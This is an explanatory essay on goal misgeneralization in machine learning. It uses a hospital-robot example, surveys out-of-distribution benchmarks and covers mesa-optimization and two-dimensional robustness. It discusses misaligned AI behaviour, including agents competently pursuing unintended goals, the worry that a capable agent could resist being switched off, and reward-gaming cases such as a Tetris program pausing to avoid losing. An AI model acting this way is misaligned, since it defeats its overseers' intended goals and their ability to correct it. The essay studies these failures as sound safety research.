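# Goal Misgeneralization Presented as Out-of-Distribution Generalization

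## Two ways to fail outside the training distribution

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine learning system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The usual example is a video-game agent trained on levels with a coin at the far end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the far end. The concern comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Related discussions outside academia go back to at least 2016. In 2022, researchers presented experiments on the problem at one of the main machine learning conferences and described it as a type of out-of-distribution generalization failure, a category their audience already knew.

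The term has since entered intergovernmental documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines goal misgeneralization as a training failure in which the system learns a goal that fits its training data but generalizes incorrectly to new data. Its glossary separately defines out-of-distribution failure, which covers any system that stops doing its intended job on inputs, environments or tasks it did not encounter in training. Goal misgeneralization seems to fall under that entry. The report's short definition of goal misgeneralization omits that the system remains competent, and without that condition it is hard to tell a wrong goal from an ordinary breakdown.

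### Training, reward and shift

Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning to train a wheeled robot to carry blood samples through a hospital, rather than writing a rule for every corridor. The robot practises, and after each trip a program assigns a reward of 1 if the samples reached the laboratory and 0 if they did not. A learning algorithm adjusts the control software so that high-reward behaviour becomes more frequent. The resulting rule, which maps sensor readings to wheel movements, is called the robot's policy.

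The practice trips include empty corridors at night, corridors full of trolleys at noon, and a lift that is out of order perhaps one day in fifty. The training distribution is this range of situations together with how often each one occurs. A hospital whose lift fails every other day therefore differs from the training distribution, even if the robot has met every situation there before.

Any such difference between training and later use is a distribution shift. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list several causes. The training data may have represented the real world poorly from the start, the world may change over time, or someone may tamper with the inputs on purpose. They add that the problem is hard to avoid because, in many applications, nobody can collect training data that matches what the system will encounter in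 use.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means performing well on situations drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Most work on it concerns supervised learning, where a model learns from examples paired with correct answers and must then perform well on test data from a different distribution. In reinforcement learning, it means earning high reward even when the observations or the world's responses to the agent's actions have changed since training.

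### One low score, two causes

During the robot's training, the laboratory was behind a green door on the ground floor, with a sign above it that the robot's camera could read. The hospital then moves the laboratory and its sign to the third floor and turns the old room into a storeroom. During the same renovation, the hospital lays a glossy new floor that creates reflections in the robot's sensors.

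One robot cannot handle the reflections, so it brakes for obstacles that are not there, reverses, gets stuck beside the lift and earns a reward of 0. Another robot, with better sensors, steers round the trolleys, gives way to a patient on crutches and reaches the green door, but it also earns 0 because it leaves the blood samples among the mops.

The robot beside the lift is a case of capability misgeneralization because it no longer acts competently after the shift. The robot at the green door still acts competently but towards the wrong end, which is goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) informally makes the same distinction, between a policy that is incompetent out of distribution and one that competently advances an unintended high-level goal. Langosco and colleagues illustrated the capability failure in the slides for their conference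 talk by changing the contrast of the image their game-playing agent received.

Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for an agent to keep its skills after the shift but pursue the wrong goal. First, training has to be varied enough to produce robust skills, because an agent that practises in too narrow an environment tends to memorize a sequence of moves. Second, there has to be a proxy goal, which earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but leads to different behaviour after the shift. The hospital robot's training met both conditions. Trolleys, people and lighting changed from trip to trip, so the robot had to learn to drive. The laboratory never moved, so "go to the laboratory" and "go to the green door" earned exactly the same reward. The two conditions do not guarantee the failure, because the goal the robot learns then depends on which is easier for its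 learning algorithm to pick up, and a coloured door may well be easier to recognize than the words on a sign.

Capability and goal can each survive the shift or not, which gives four combinations.

| | Intended goal kept | Intended goal lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability kept** | Takes the lift and delivers to the new laboratory. Reward 1. | Drives smoothly to the green door and leaves the samples in the store. Reward 0. |
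| **Capability lost** | Sets off for the new laboratory and gets stuck. Reward 0. | Sets off for the green door and gets stuck. Reward 0. |

An observer can tell the two cells in the bottom row apart only if the robot gets far enough to show a direction. A robot that spins on the spot gives no evidence about its goal. Langosco and colleagues list only three ways a maze-solving policy might behave after a distribution shift: it solves the maze wherever the goal is, it travels reliably to where the goal used to be, or it flounders. They have no separate case for a policy with the right goal and too little skill, so in practice "capability misgeneralization" covers the whole bottom row.

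The top right cell has its own difficulty, because the robot's goal is inferred from its behaviour rather than found by inspecting its internals. Langosco and colleagues call a goal inferred this way a behavioral objective. "Green door" fits the robot's trips, but so does "the end of the ground-floor corridor". Further tests could distinguish the two, but for the hospital either is enough to establish that the robot was not heading for the laboratory.

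Suppose the hospital counts only deliveries and finds that, after the move, 40 samples in 100 arrive. The count would be the same whether the other 60 were stuck beside the lift or had all gone to the store, but the two failures need different repairs. Better sensors would help the robot that gets stuck, but not the one that goes to the green door. That robot needs training in which the laboratory changes location, or some other reason to prefer the sign to the door.

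*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a policy that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that rates the predicted outcomes. If the ratings are systematically biased, more accurate predictions can make the policy better at reaching the wrong outcome. Some interventions that normally improve generalization may therefore be useless or even harmful when the policy has learned the wrong goal. This argument is based on how such a planner works and has not been tested by measurement, but it gives a practical reason to keep the two failures apart.

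Langosco and colleagues also distinguish the two failures by severity. An agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent agent, they write, risks only accidents. Accidents can be serious too, but the difference they have in mind is that a skilled agent with a wrong goal works around obstacles, including some that people put in its way, and an incompetent one does not.

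### When the reward itself is wrong

Alignment researchers had an older explanation for why systems pursue unintended goals, called reward misspecification, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues, who call it goal misspecification, cite an experiment in which feedback on an AI system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, but not right more often. The people giving feedback wanted correct answers but in effect rewarded persuasive ones.

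Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct. This is the main point of *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022), an article by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, which contrasts the problem with specification gaming, where a system exploits a poor choice of what to reward. The paper that the article introduces, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), classifies the problem as a specific form of robustness failure in learning algorithms. Langosco and colleagues also class it as a robustness failure.

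One can distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by using the training reward function to score the system's behaviour in the new setting. The unintended behaviour scores highly under reward misspecification, as Langosco and colleagues note in a footnote, but poorly under goal misgeneralization, because the system is pursuing something other than what the reward measures.

The diagnosis of the hospital robot's failure depends on the reward its designers wrote. They rewarded the robot for getting samples to the laboratory, so a delivery to the store gets a reward of 0 and the failure is goal misgeneralization. If an engineer had instead rewarded it for reaching the green door, training would have gone identically. After the move, the robot would still take the samples to the same place in the store, but it would get a reward of 1, and the fault would lie in the specification.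 Someone watching the robot could not tell the two cases apart. Langosco and colleagues concede that the two problems can produce similar failures when a designer specifies a proxy that works in training and fails outside it.

A correct reward function also gives only limited protection against goal misgeneralization. It may assign the right reward to every possible trip, but the learning algorithm receives rewards only for the trips the robot makes in training, and the laboratory was behind the green door on all of those.

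The test is harder to apply to systems trained on human judgements, since people may disagree about what the reward would have been. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* relays a conjecture about InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions. The model gave competent answers to questions its developers did not mean it to answer, such as how to commit crimes, and the conjecture is that this resulted from goal misgeneralization rather than a misspecified reward. Settling this would require knowing how the raters would have scored those answers.

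### How a conference judges a paper

Langosco and colleagues published their experiments at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, where each submission has to fit into a list of subject areas. The ICML (2022) call for papers listed seven areas, including "trustworthy machine learning", with accountability, causality, fairness, privacy and robustness as examples. The list did not mention safety, although it was explicitly open-ended. The ICML (2026) call names safety alongside robustness in that area.

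In 2022, researchers could still openly present a paper as alignment work. The conference page for the paper by Langosco and colleagues lists eight keywords, including "DL: Robustness" (DL for deep learning) and "SA: Fairness, Equity, Justice and Safety". The introduction even mentions human disempowerment by advanced AI. The paper was therefore presented as robustness research while keeping its safety motive explicit.

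Subject areas matter because researchers from the subfield judge the submissions. ICML (2026) currently asks reviewers to state their expertise and bid on the submissions they would like to review. The organizers also score how well each reviewer matches each paper, and these scores affect which papers reviewers see when they bid (ICML, 2026). Each reviewer takes about five or six submissions and must normally have been a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed papers at related venues. ICML also requires an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees reviewing for a batch of papers, to check that every submission has four qualified reviewers.

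Under the 2026 rules, reviewers rate a paper's soundness, presentation, significance and originality. To recommend a plain "accept", they should find the evaluation good and expect the paper either to matter a great deal to one part of AI or to matter at least moderately to several. They also ask how the work compares with earlier work. Experimental subfields usually make that comparison with a benchmark, which is a shared set of test tasks; a metric, which is the number everyone reports on it; and baselines, which are simpler or earlier methods used to judge whether the new result is meaningful. The 2022 conference organized its reviewing differently, in two phases, but its criteria were similar, with emphasis on how objectively a paper established its results and whether others could reproduce them.

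Reviewers from robustness research know how to test a claim about distribution shift by training a system in one setting, testing it in another, and comparing the scores. They had no such routine for a claim that a system "has the wrong goal". Langosco and colleagues presented their experiments as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, so there was no earlier benchmark to compare them with, and a reviewer might reasonably have asked what "goal" meant for a neural network that plays a video game. Calling the problem an OOD generalization failure partly addresses these concerns in advance and makes the paper more likely to reach someone who can check it.

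However, the routine's usual metric is performance after the shift, and the robot beside the lift and the robot at the green door both score 0 on it. Langosco and colleagues criticize earlier out-of-distribution (OOD) research for largely failing to separate the two failures, and then classify their own finding, goal misgeneralization, as an OOD generalization problem. How does that classification help, and what does it hide?

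## What out-of-distribution benchmarks measured, 2018 to 2021

Before 2022, researchers used a small set of public benchmarks to test performance after a distribution shift. Most of these tested classifiers, which assign a label to an input such as a photograph. Each benchmark reported an accuracy, an error rate or an average reward, but the benchmarks changed different things between training and test, so a low score meant something different on each.

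### Damaged photographs and unfamiliar hospitals

ImageNet-C, which first appeared in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), tests whether image classifiers cope with poor picture quality. The standard version, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), uses the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Software damages these images in 15 ways, including noise, motion blur, fog and pixelation, at five levels of severity. A classifier trains on clean images and then labels the damaged ones.

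Some kinds of damage make recognition much harder than others. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a classifier's error rates over the five severities $s$ of a corruption $c$, then divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50, a later and more accurate network, scored 76.7.

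Corruption error mixes general accuracy with robustness. Suppose AlexNet mislabels 44% of clean images and 80% of foggy ones, while a newer network mislabels 24% and 60%. The newer network's corruption error for fog is its error rate divided by AlexNet's, 60/80 or 75%, which looks like an improvement in robustness. Yet fog added 36 percentage points of error to both networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a second metric that subtracts the clean error before dividing, which gives the newer network 36/36, or 100%. By that measure, they found negligible change between AlexNet and the ResNet family.

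Robustness researchers already knew that a single score could combine two things, and they reported a second one. But neither metric records which wrong label the classifier gave. A bad score is usually taken to mean that the damage kept the network from recognizing the object, which is a failure of capability.

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) argued that artificially corrupted data does not reflect the shifts that systems meet in use, and that robustness to one kind of shift does not necessarily carry over to another. They assembled ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, including tissue slides from different hospitals, wildlife photographs from different camera traps, and satellite images from different regions and years. Every example belongs to a domain $d$, such as one hospital, with its own distribution $P_d$. The training distribution is a mixture of these, $\sum_d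 q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$, and the test distribution mixes them with different weights.

When the test domains are entirely new, as when a tumour detector moves to another hospital, WILDS typically scores a model on its average performance. When the test domains all appeared in training but in different proportions, it typically uses performance on the worst domain. For example, a classifier that identifies land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, and the lower figure is its reported score.

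The worst-domain score shows where a classifier fails, which an average would hide, but not how it fails. A classifier that labels African schools almost at random could have the same accuracy as one that reliably mistakes them for shopping malls. Koh and colleagues also selected datasets in which the shift clearly reduced performance and left out several in which it did not. That is sensible for a benchmark meant to encourage better methods, but it means that a shift counted as interesting only if it lowered the score.

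Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed because new training methods appeared every year and their inventors tested them on different data under different rules. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets under identical conditions. Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They train on all but one domain, measure accuracy on the one left out, repeat this for every domain and report the average.

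"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" reported that, across 45,900 trained networks, no specialized method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. With settings chosen on data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and the best alternative 67.2%. This result gave reviewers good reason to distrust any method claimed to fix distribution shift that had not been compared with a strong baseline.

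### New levels of the same games

In reinforcement learning, the corresponding benchmark was Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built it because agents trained on a fixed set of levels often memorize them. In one experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels seemed to make good progress. When the researchers shuffled the sequence, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

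Procgen's software can generate practically unlimited levels. Under the standard protocol, an agent trains on 500 of them (200 in the easy version) and then plays levels from the game's full distribution. The score is the mean reward per level. To combine games with different point scales, Cobbe and colleagues rescale the reward $R$ to

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

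where $R_{\min}$ is what an agent earns when its view of the screen is blocked. In CoinRun, the game with the coin, the maximum is 10 and the blocked agent earns 5. An agent can therefore collect half the available reward without seeing anything, presumably because running and jumping to the right is often enough.

A low Procgen score normally means the agent has overfitted to its training levels. Closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 training levels. The test levels are new to the agent, but they come from the same generator, so the protocol does not test distribution shift in the usual sense. Langosco and colleagues describe Procgen as a test of generalization to within-distribution tasks. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), which reports on a Procgen competition, contrasts generalization across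 a distribution of tasks with invariance to a shift between domains.

In Procgen's CoinRun, the level generator always puts the coin at the far right, in both training and test levels. An agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs to the right can therefore both get full marks. Testing on more levels from this generator would never distinguish them, so Procgen had to be altered before it could show goal misgeneralization.

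### Two agents with the same average

Suppose someone does make that change and puts the coin, worth 10 points, in a random place in each of 100 levels. Agent A plays badly, dying in 70 levels and getting the coin in the other 30. Agent B never dies, but it runs past the coin to the end in 70 levels and touches the coin in the other 30 only because it lies in the agent's path. Each agent scores 300 points, an average of 3.0 per level.

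If the end of each level now carries a 10-point penalty, Agent A still averages 3.0, because it never gets that far without the coin. Agent B behaves as before but incurs the penalty 70 times, so its average falls to (300 − 700)/100, or −4.0.

| | Dies | Gets the coin | Reaches the end without it | Average reward | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 70 | 30 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
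| **Agent B** | 0 | 30 | 70 | 3.0 | −4.0 |

The original score did not show this difference. The second measurement that separates the agents is a count of how many levels ended with the agent dying or getting stuck, getting the coin, or reaching the end without it. Langosco and colleagues counted such outcomes in their altered Procgen levels. They also calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, which gives a base rate for touching coins by accident. Without that base rate, Agent B's 30 coins might look like evidence of some interest in coins.

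The outcomes show that Agent B has skill but does not seek the coin. They also show that Agent A lacks skill, but not what it was trying to reach. An agent that always runs for the end, hits the coin by accident in 30 levels and dies on the way in the other 70 would have the same row in the table as Agent A.

### Below chance on Colored MNIST

Langosco and colleagues complained that earlier research largely did not separate the two failures. That criticism applies reasonably well to Procgen, ImageNet-C and WILDS. It applies less well to benchmarks built around a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not after the shift.

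The best known of these is Colored MNIST. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made it for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The classifier has to output 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They first reversed the label on a random quarter of the images, so a classifier that relies only on the digit's shape can be at most 75% accurate. They then coloured each digit red or green, so that colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

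Given these percentages, a classifier that looks only at colour would average 85% over the two training environments and get 10% on the test. One that looks only at shape would get 75% in all three environments, and guessing would get 50%.

Ordinary training produced a classifier with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment. With two possible answers, random guessing would score about 50%, so a classifier that is wrong 83% of the time must be consistently using some real feature of the images. Reversing its answers would produce a good classifier for the test environment. This looks very much like Agent B, and here an ordinary accuracy score was enough to detect it.

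However, averaging can hide the result again. DomainBed reports an average accuracy of 52.0% for ordinary training on Colored MNIST, about what guessing would score. The appendix gives the accuracies on the three hidden domains as 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%. The 10.0% is from the domain with reversed colours, and is exactly what a classifier that used only colour would score there.

Results between 10% and 50% are harder to interpret. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose training settings using data from the test domain, ordinary training reached 30.0% in the reversed domain. A classifier that follows colour on half the images and guesses on the rest would score 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30%. A classifier that never guesses, but follows colour on about 69% of the images and shape on the other 31%, would also score 30%. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a classifier is partly incompetent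 or always uses a real cue but often the wrong one.

### How invariant risk minimization works

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test a remedy for a problem with ordinary training. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, pools all the data and minimizes the average error, which discards the information about which environment each example came from. That information is useful here because colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both.

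Invariant risk minimization keeps the environments separate. It divides the network into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the image, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into an answer. The aim is to find features for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. With $R^e$ for the average error in environment $e$, the problem is

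$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{for all } e$$

The constraint rules out a representation that keeps only colour, because no single classifier using it is best in both environments. The best classifier is 80% confident that a red digit has the label 1 in the first environment and 90% confident in the second. A representation that keeps only shape satisfies the constraint, since the right level of confidence is 75% in both environments.

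Solving this problem directly would require a separate search for the best classifier at every step. The practical version fixes the classifier at the number 1.0 and adds a penalty instead:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

The second term measures how quickly the error in an environment would change if the classifier moved slightly away from 1.0. If the term is zero in every environment, small adjustments would not help in any of them. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much training accuracy the method gives up for this stability.

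On Colored MNIST, the method reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% on the test. A network trained on greyscale images, which could not use colour, got 73.0% on the test. The improvement over 17.1% was large, but later work found it fragile. In DomainBed, the method scored 65.2% in the reversed domain when researchers chose its settings with data from that domain, and 10.1% when they used only training data, which is the only option for a user who does not yet know what the shift will be.

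*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reported no gain over ordinary training on a different coloured version of MNIST, with the data divided into environments in two different ways. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the two cues, so that colour was reliable and the digit misleading, and the practical version of invariant risk minimization failed most clearly in that test.

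The method also requires the spurious cue to be more reliable in some training environments than in others. If the coin lies at the far right in every training level, position predicts the reward perfectly in every environment, so the constraint does not rule it out.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) grouped such failures under the term "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on new data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different distribution, where the intended rule would still work.

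"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (2020) gives a simple example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. The network learned location. On images where location no longer predicted the category, its accuracy fell to chance.

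The star-and-moon network used a wrong cue as consistently as the colour reader in Colored MNIST, but it scored at chance because the two tests differed. Arjovsky and colleagues reversed the link between cue and label, which pushes the accuracy of a network that relies on the cue below chance. If a test only breaks the link, a network that competently uses the wrong cue scores the same as one that has learned nothing. A below-chance score is therefore good evidence that a network uses a wrong cue, but a score at chance does not show that it is incompetent.

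Geirhos and colleagues describe a better test for this purpose, which uses images in which two cues conflict. For example, standard networks tend to label a picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. The tester records which cue the answer follows, not only whether the answer is right. For classifiers, this is close to the outcome count that separated Agent A from Agent B.

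"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" comes close to describing goal misgeneralization. It points out that neural networks often generalize very widely. For example, a network may confidently label an abstract pattern as a guitar, although no person would. The paper concludes that the typical error is "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". A reviewer in 2022 could reasonably have asked whether goal misgeneralization was just shortcut learning by agents. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and classify both as competent misgeneralization.

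The account of shortcuts by Geirhos and colleagues has a gap, though, because its examples of agents are not cases of goal misgeneralization. Their main reinforcement learning examples are cases of reward misspecification, such as a Tetris program that paused the game to avoid losing. They also mention robots that adapt too closely to a simulator and then struggle in the real world, which is usually a loss of skill.

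### Many models that fit equally well

The goals "get the coin" and "go right" fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of ambiguity in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified if it could return many models that perform equally well on data from the training distribution. Which one it returns may depend on arbitrary details, such as the network's random starting values.

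One of their illustrations is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long an infection lasts. A transmission rate of 0.5 per day with infections lasting four days gives a growth rate of 0.25, as does a transmission rate of 0.35 with infections lasting ten days. Both fit early case counts equally well, but in the standard model the first epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once and the second with about 36%.

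D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary ImageNet images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On the most heavily pixelated images of ImageNet-C, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The shift lowered accuracy and also revealed differences between networks that had performed almost identically on ordinary images.

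They distinguish this from a second situation, in which the wrong cue works better in training. Their example is skin-cancer images. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around suspicious lesions, and a model that uses the marks can beat one that uses only the skin. Colored MNIST is the same kind of case. Colour is right 85% of the time in training and shape only 75%, so a model that relied on the digit's shape would have lower training accuracy. In CoinRun, the two cues work equally well in training, so relying on the coin would not reduce performance. A method that solves Colored MNIST, the most revealing of the older benchmarks, may therefore not help with CoinRun, or vice versa.

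A language experiment by D'Amour and colleagues comes closer to measuring a model's skill separately from its reliance on a cue. They trained 100 versions of a model to rate how similar two sentences are, and every version's ratings had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with human ratings. They then tested whether each version rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions, so models with nearly equal skill relied on gender to very different degrees. However, the experiment measured skill on ordinary test data, so it does not show whether that skill would hold up under a distribution shift.

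D'Amour and colleagues warn that aggregate scores can hide such patterns. They recommend testing subgroups separately and changing one feature of an input at a time. The tools for a second measurement existed by 2020, but researchers used them mainly to diagnose particular models, and benchmark tables still ranked methods by one number.

### Two kinds of shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) argued that no method reliably beat ordinary training on DomainBed because the benchmarks contained two kinds of shift and most methods could handle at most one.

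Diversity shift occurs when the test data have features that never appear in training, or vice versa, as when a classifier trained only on photographs has to label cartoons. Correlation shift occurs when the same features appear in both sets but go with different labels, as colour does in Colored MNIST.

Ye and colleagues measure both kinds on features $z$ that do not determine the label. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of features that occur in only one of them, and $\mathcal{T}$ the set that occur in both. Then

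$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_y |p(y\mid z) - q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution.

Both shifts can be worked out by hand for Colored MNIST if colour is the only feature that counts. Half the images are red and half are green in both training and test, so the test has no new colours and the diversity shift is 0. With the two training environments pooled equally, a red digit has the label 1 with probability 0.85 in training and 0.10 in the test. The difference is 0.75 for each of the two labels, or 1.5 in total, and the same holds for green. Weighting each colour's total by 0.5, adding the two and halving the result gives a correlation shift of ½ × 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Nobody can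 list all the features of real images, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell the training and test data apart and estimate both shifts from the features it learns.

Most existing datasets had mainly one kind of shift. On four datasets with mostly diversity shift, only three of 15 specialized algorithms ranked above ordinary training. Ye and colleagues recommend testing every method on datasets from both groups. Dividing datasets by kind of shift is still in use. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of a family of interpretable models, calls the division particularly useful and lists WILDS among the main benchmarks, along with collections for testing language models.

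The two shifts seem to match the two failures. The hospital's glossy new floor produces sensor readings that were absent from the robot's training, which is a diversity shift, and the robot gets stuck. Moving the laboratory breaks the link between the laboratory and the green door, which is a correlation shift, and the robot goes to the wrong room.

Types of shift correspond only roughly to types of failure, because Ye and colleagues classify differences between datasets, while a failure is something a particular system does. Moving the coin to the middle of a CoinRun level breaks the link between the coin and the far right, but it also produces images the agent has never seen. One agent may run past the coin, while another may stop in front of it and get stuck. Knowing the type of shift helps a researcher guess which failure to look for, but the researcher still has to watch the agent to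 see which one occurs.

### What a classifier's answers leave out

Spurious-feature benchmarks had thus already shown systems using the wrong cue competently. They lacked two things that matter for goal misgeneralization.

The first is action over time. A classifier gives one answer per image, and that answer has no effect on the next image. With no enemies to avoid or route to plan, it never works around an obstacle to reach a wrong goal. For the same reason, Colored MNIST has no equivalent of the penalty at the end of the level. A wrong label counts the same whether the classifier picked it at random or by colour.

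The second is a separate measure of competence after the shift. On Colored MNIST, researchers infer competence from accuracy far below chance, but they can't do this when scores are intermediate or when a test breaks a correlation without reversing it. Alignment researchers later proposed treating the two as separate axes of robustness.

Langosco and colleagues think it is difficult to separate capability failures from goal failures in supervised learning. They point to adversarial examples, tiny changes to an image that completely change a network's answer. One researcher may regard these as a failure to recognize the object, while another may hold that the network is correctly using real patterns in the pixels that people cannot see. They argue that the distinction has a firmer basis in reinforcement learning, because capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works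 and the goal to understanding what it rewards. In CoinRun, for example, an agent can show that it knows how to jump over a chasm whether or not it then goes for the coin.

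## How an alignment worry was reworded for robustness researchers, 2019 to 2022

While robustness researchers were building these benchmarks, alignment researchers were discussing competent systems with wrong goals, mostly outside academic journals and without experiments. Langosco and colleagues list some names used at the time, including "optimization daemons", "inner optimizers" and "inner alignment". A common example was evolution. Natural selection favours people who leave many descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about how many they leave.

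### A search inside the model

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and three colleagues, gave the discussion a standard vocabulary in 2019. The paper is about mesa-optimizers, trained models that themselves search for actions that score well on an internal objective. The base objective is the goal that designers train the model on, and the mesa-objective is the goal inside the model. Training selects for good performance on the base objective, so a model will do well if its mesa-objective leads to the same actions in training, even if the two objectives would lead to different actions elsewhere.

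Suppose that before each trip the hospital robot considers several routes, predicts where each one ends, rates the endings and takes the route with the highest rating. If the ratings favour green doors, the robot is a mesa-optimizer with the wrong mesa-objective. Another robot might reach the same door without any search, using learned habits such as turning left at the fire extinguisher and speeding up when a patch of green grows larger in the camera. After the laboratory moves, both robots leave the samples in the store.

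If someone locked the usual corridor, the searching robot might find another way to the green door, while the robot with habits would probably stop. But nobody can tell them apart by counting deliveries, and finding a search process inside a trained network is itself a research problem. Claims about mesa-optimizers were therefore hard to present to robustness researchers, who usually rely on a model's performance on test data as evidence.

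### Robustness with two axes

Langosco and colleagues credit Hubinger's group, and separately one of its members, Vladimir Mikulik, with perhaps the first explicit distinction between capability failures and alignment failures. This work produced the idea of two-dimensional robustness, which treats capability and alignment as separate axes. Training selects a mesa-optimizer for good behaviour on the training distribution, so it is most likely to fail after the distribution shifts. Its skills may then stop working, or they may keep working while its objective diverges from the intended one.

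On a single scale, more robustness is always better. With two axes it can be worse, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that after the renovation the robot completes a trip, to whichever room it is heading for, with probability $c$. Independently of that, it heads for the laboratory with probability $g$ and for the store otherwise. A delivery is worth 1 to the hospital and a stuck robot is worth 0. Samples left in the store cost $h$, because a nurse has to draw the patient's blood again. The average value of a trip is

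$$V = c\,\big[g - (1-g)h\big]$$

Better driving raises this value only if $g$ is greater than $h/(1+h)$. If losing a sample does four times as much harm as a delivery does good, the threshold is 0.8. A robot that heads for the laboratory 70% of the time is below that threshold, so its average value falls from −0.25 when it completes half its trips to −0.5 when it completes all of them. But deliveries double from 35 to 70 per 100 trips, so a hospital that counts only deliveries would report a large improvement.

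Alignment researchers worried about more serious harms than lost samples. An agent that handles new situations well may also be good at resisting people who try to switch it off. The researchers concluded that, for some systems, being totally confused in a new situation would be better than competently pursuing the wrong objective.

They also acknowledged that nobody could measure the two axes as clearly as a single robustness score, which is the drop in performance on the base objective between the training distribution and the new one. In the example I assigned values to $c$ and $g$, but an evaluator who sees 35 deliveries in 100 trips cannot infer $c$ and $g$ from that result. The robot may complete half its trips and choose the right room 70% of the time, or the other way round, or it may always choose the right room and complete only 35% of its trips.

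Some alignment researchers doubted that capability robustness and objective robustness were separate axes, and asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. An image classifier fooled by an adversarial example is an ambiguous case. It runs no search and has no mesa-objective, which suggests a capability failure, but if its objective is to label pandas correctly, one could equally say that it has lost that objective. A better candidate is a robot that searches for a path with high reward, using a reward function that engineers wrote. On difficult terrain, the search may return a poor path. Because anyone can read the reward function in the robot's code, it seems natural to attribute the failure to the search.

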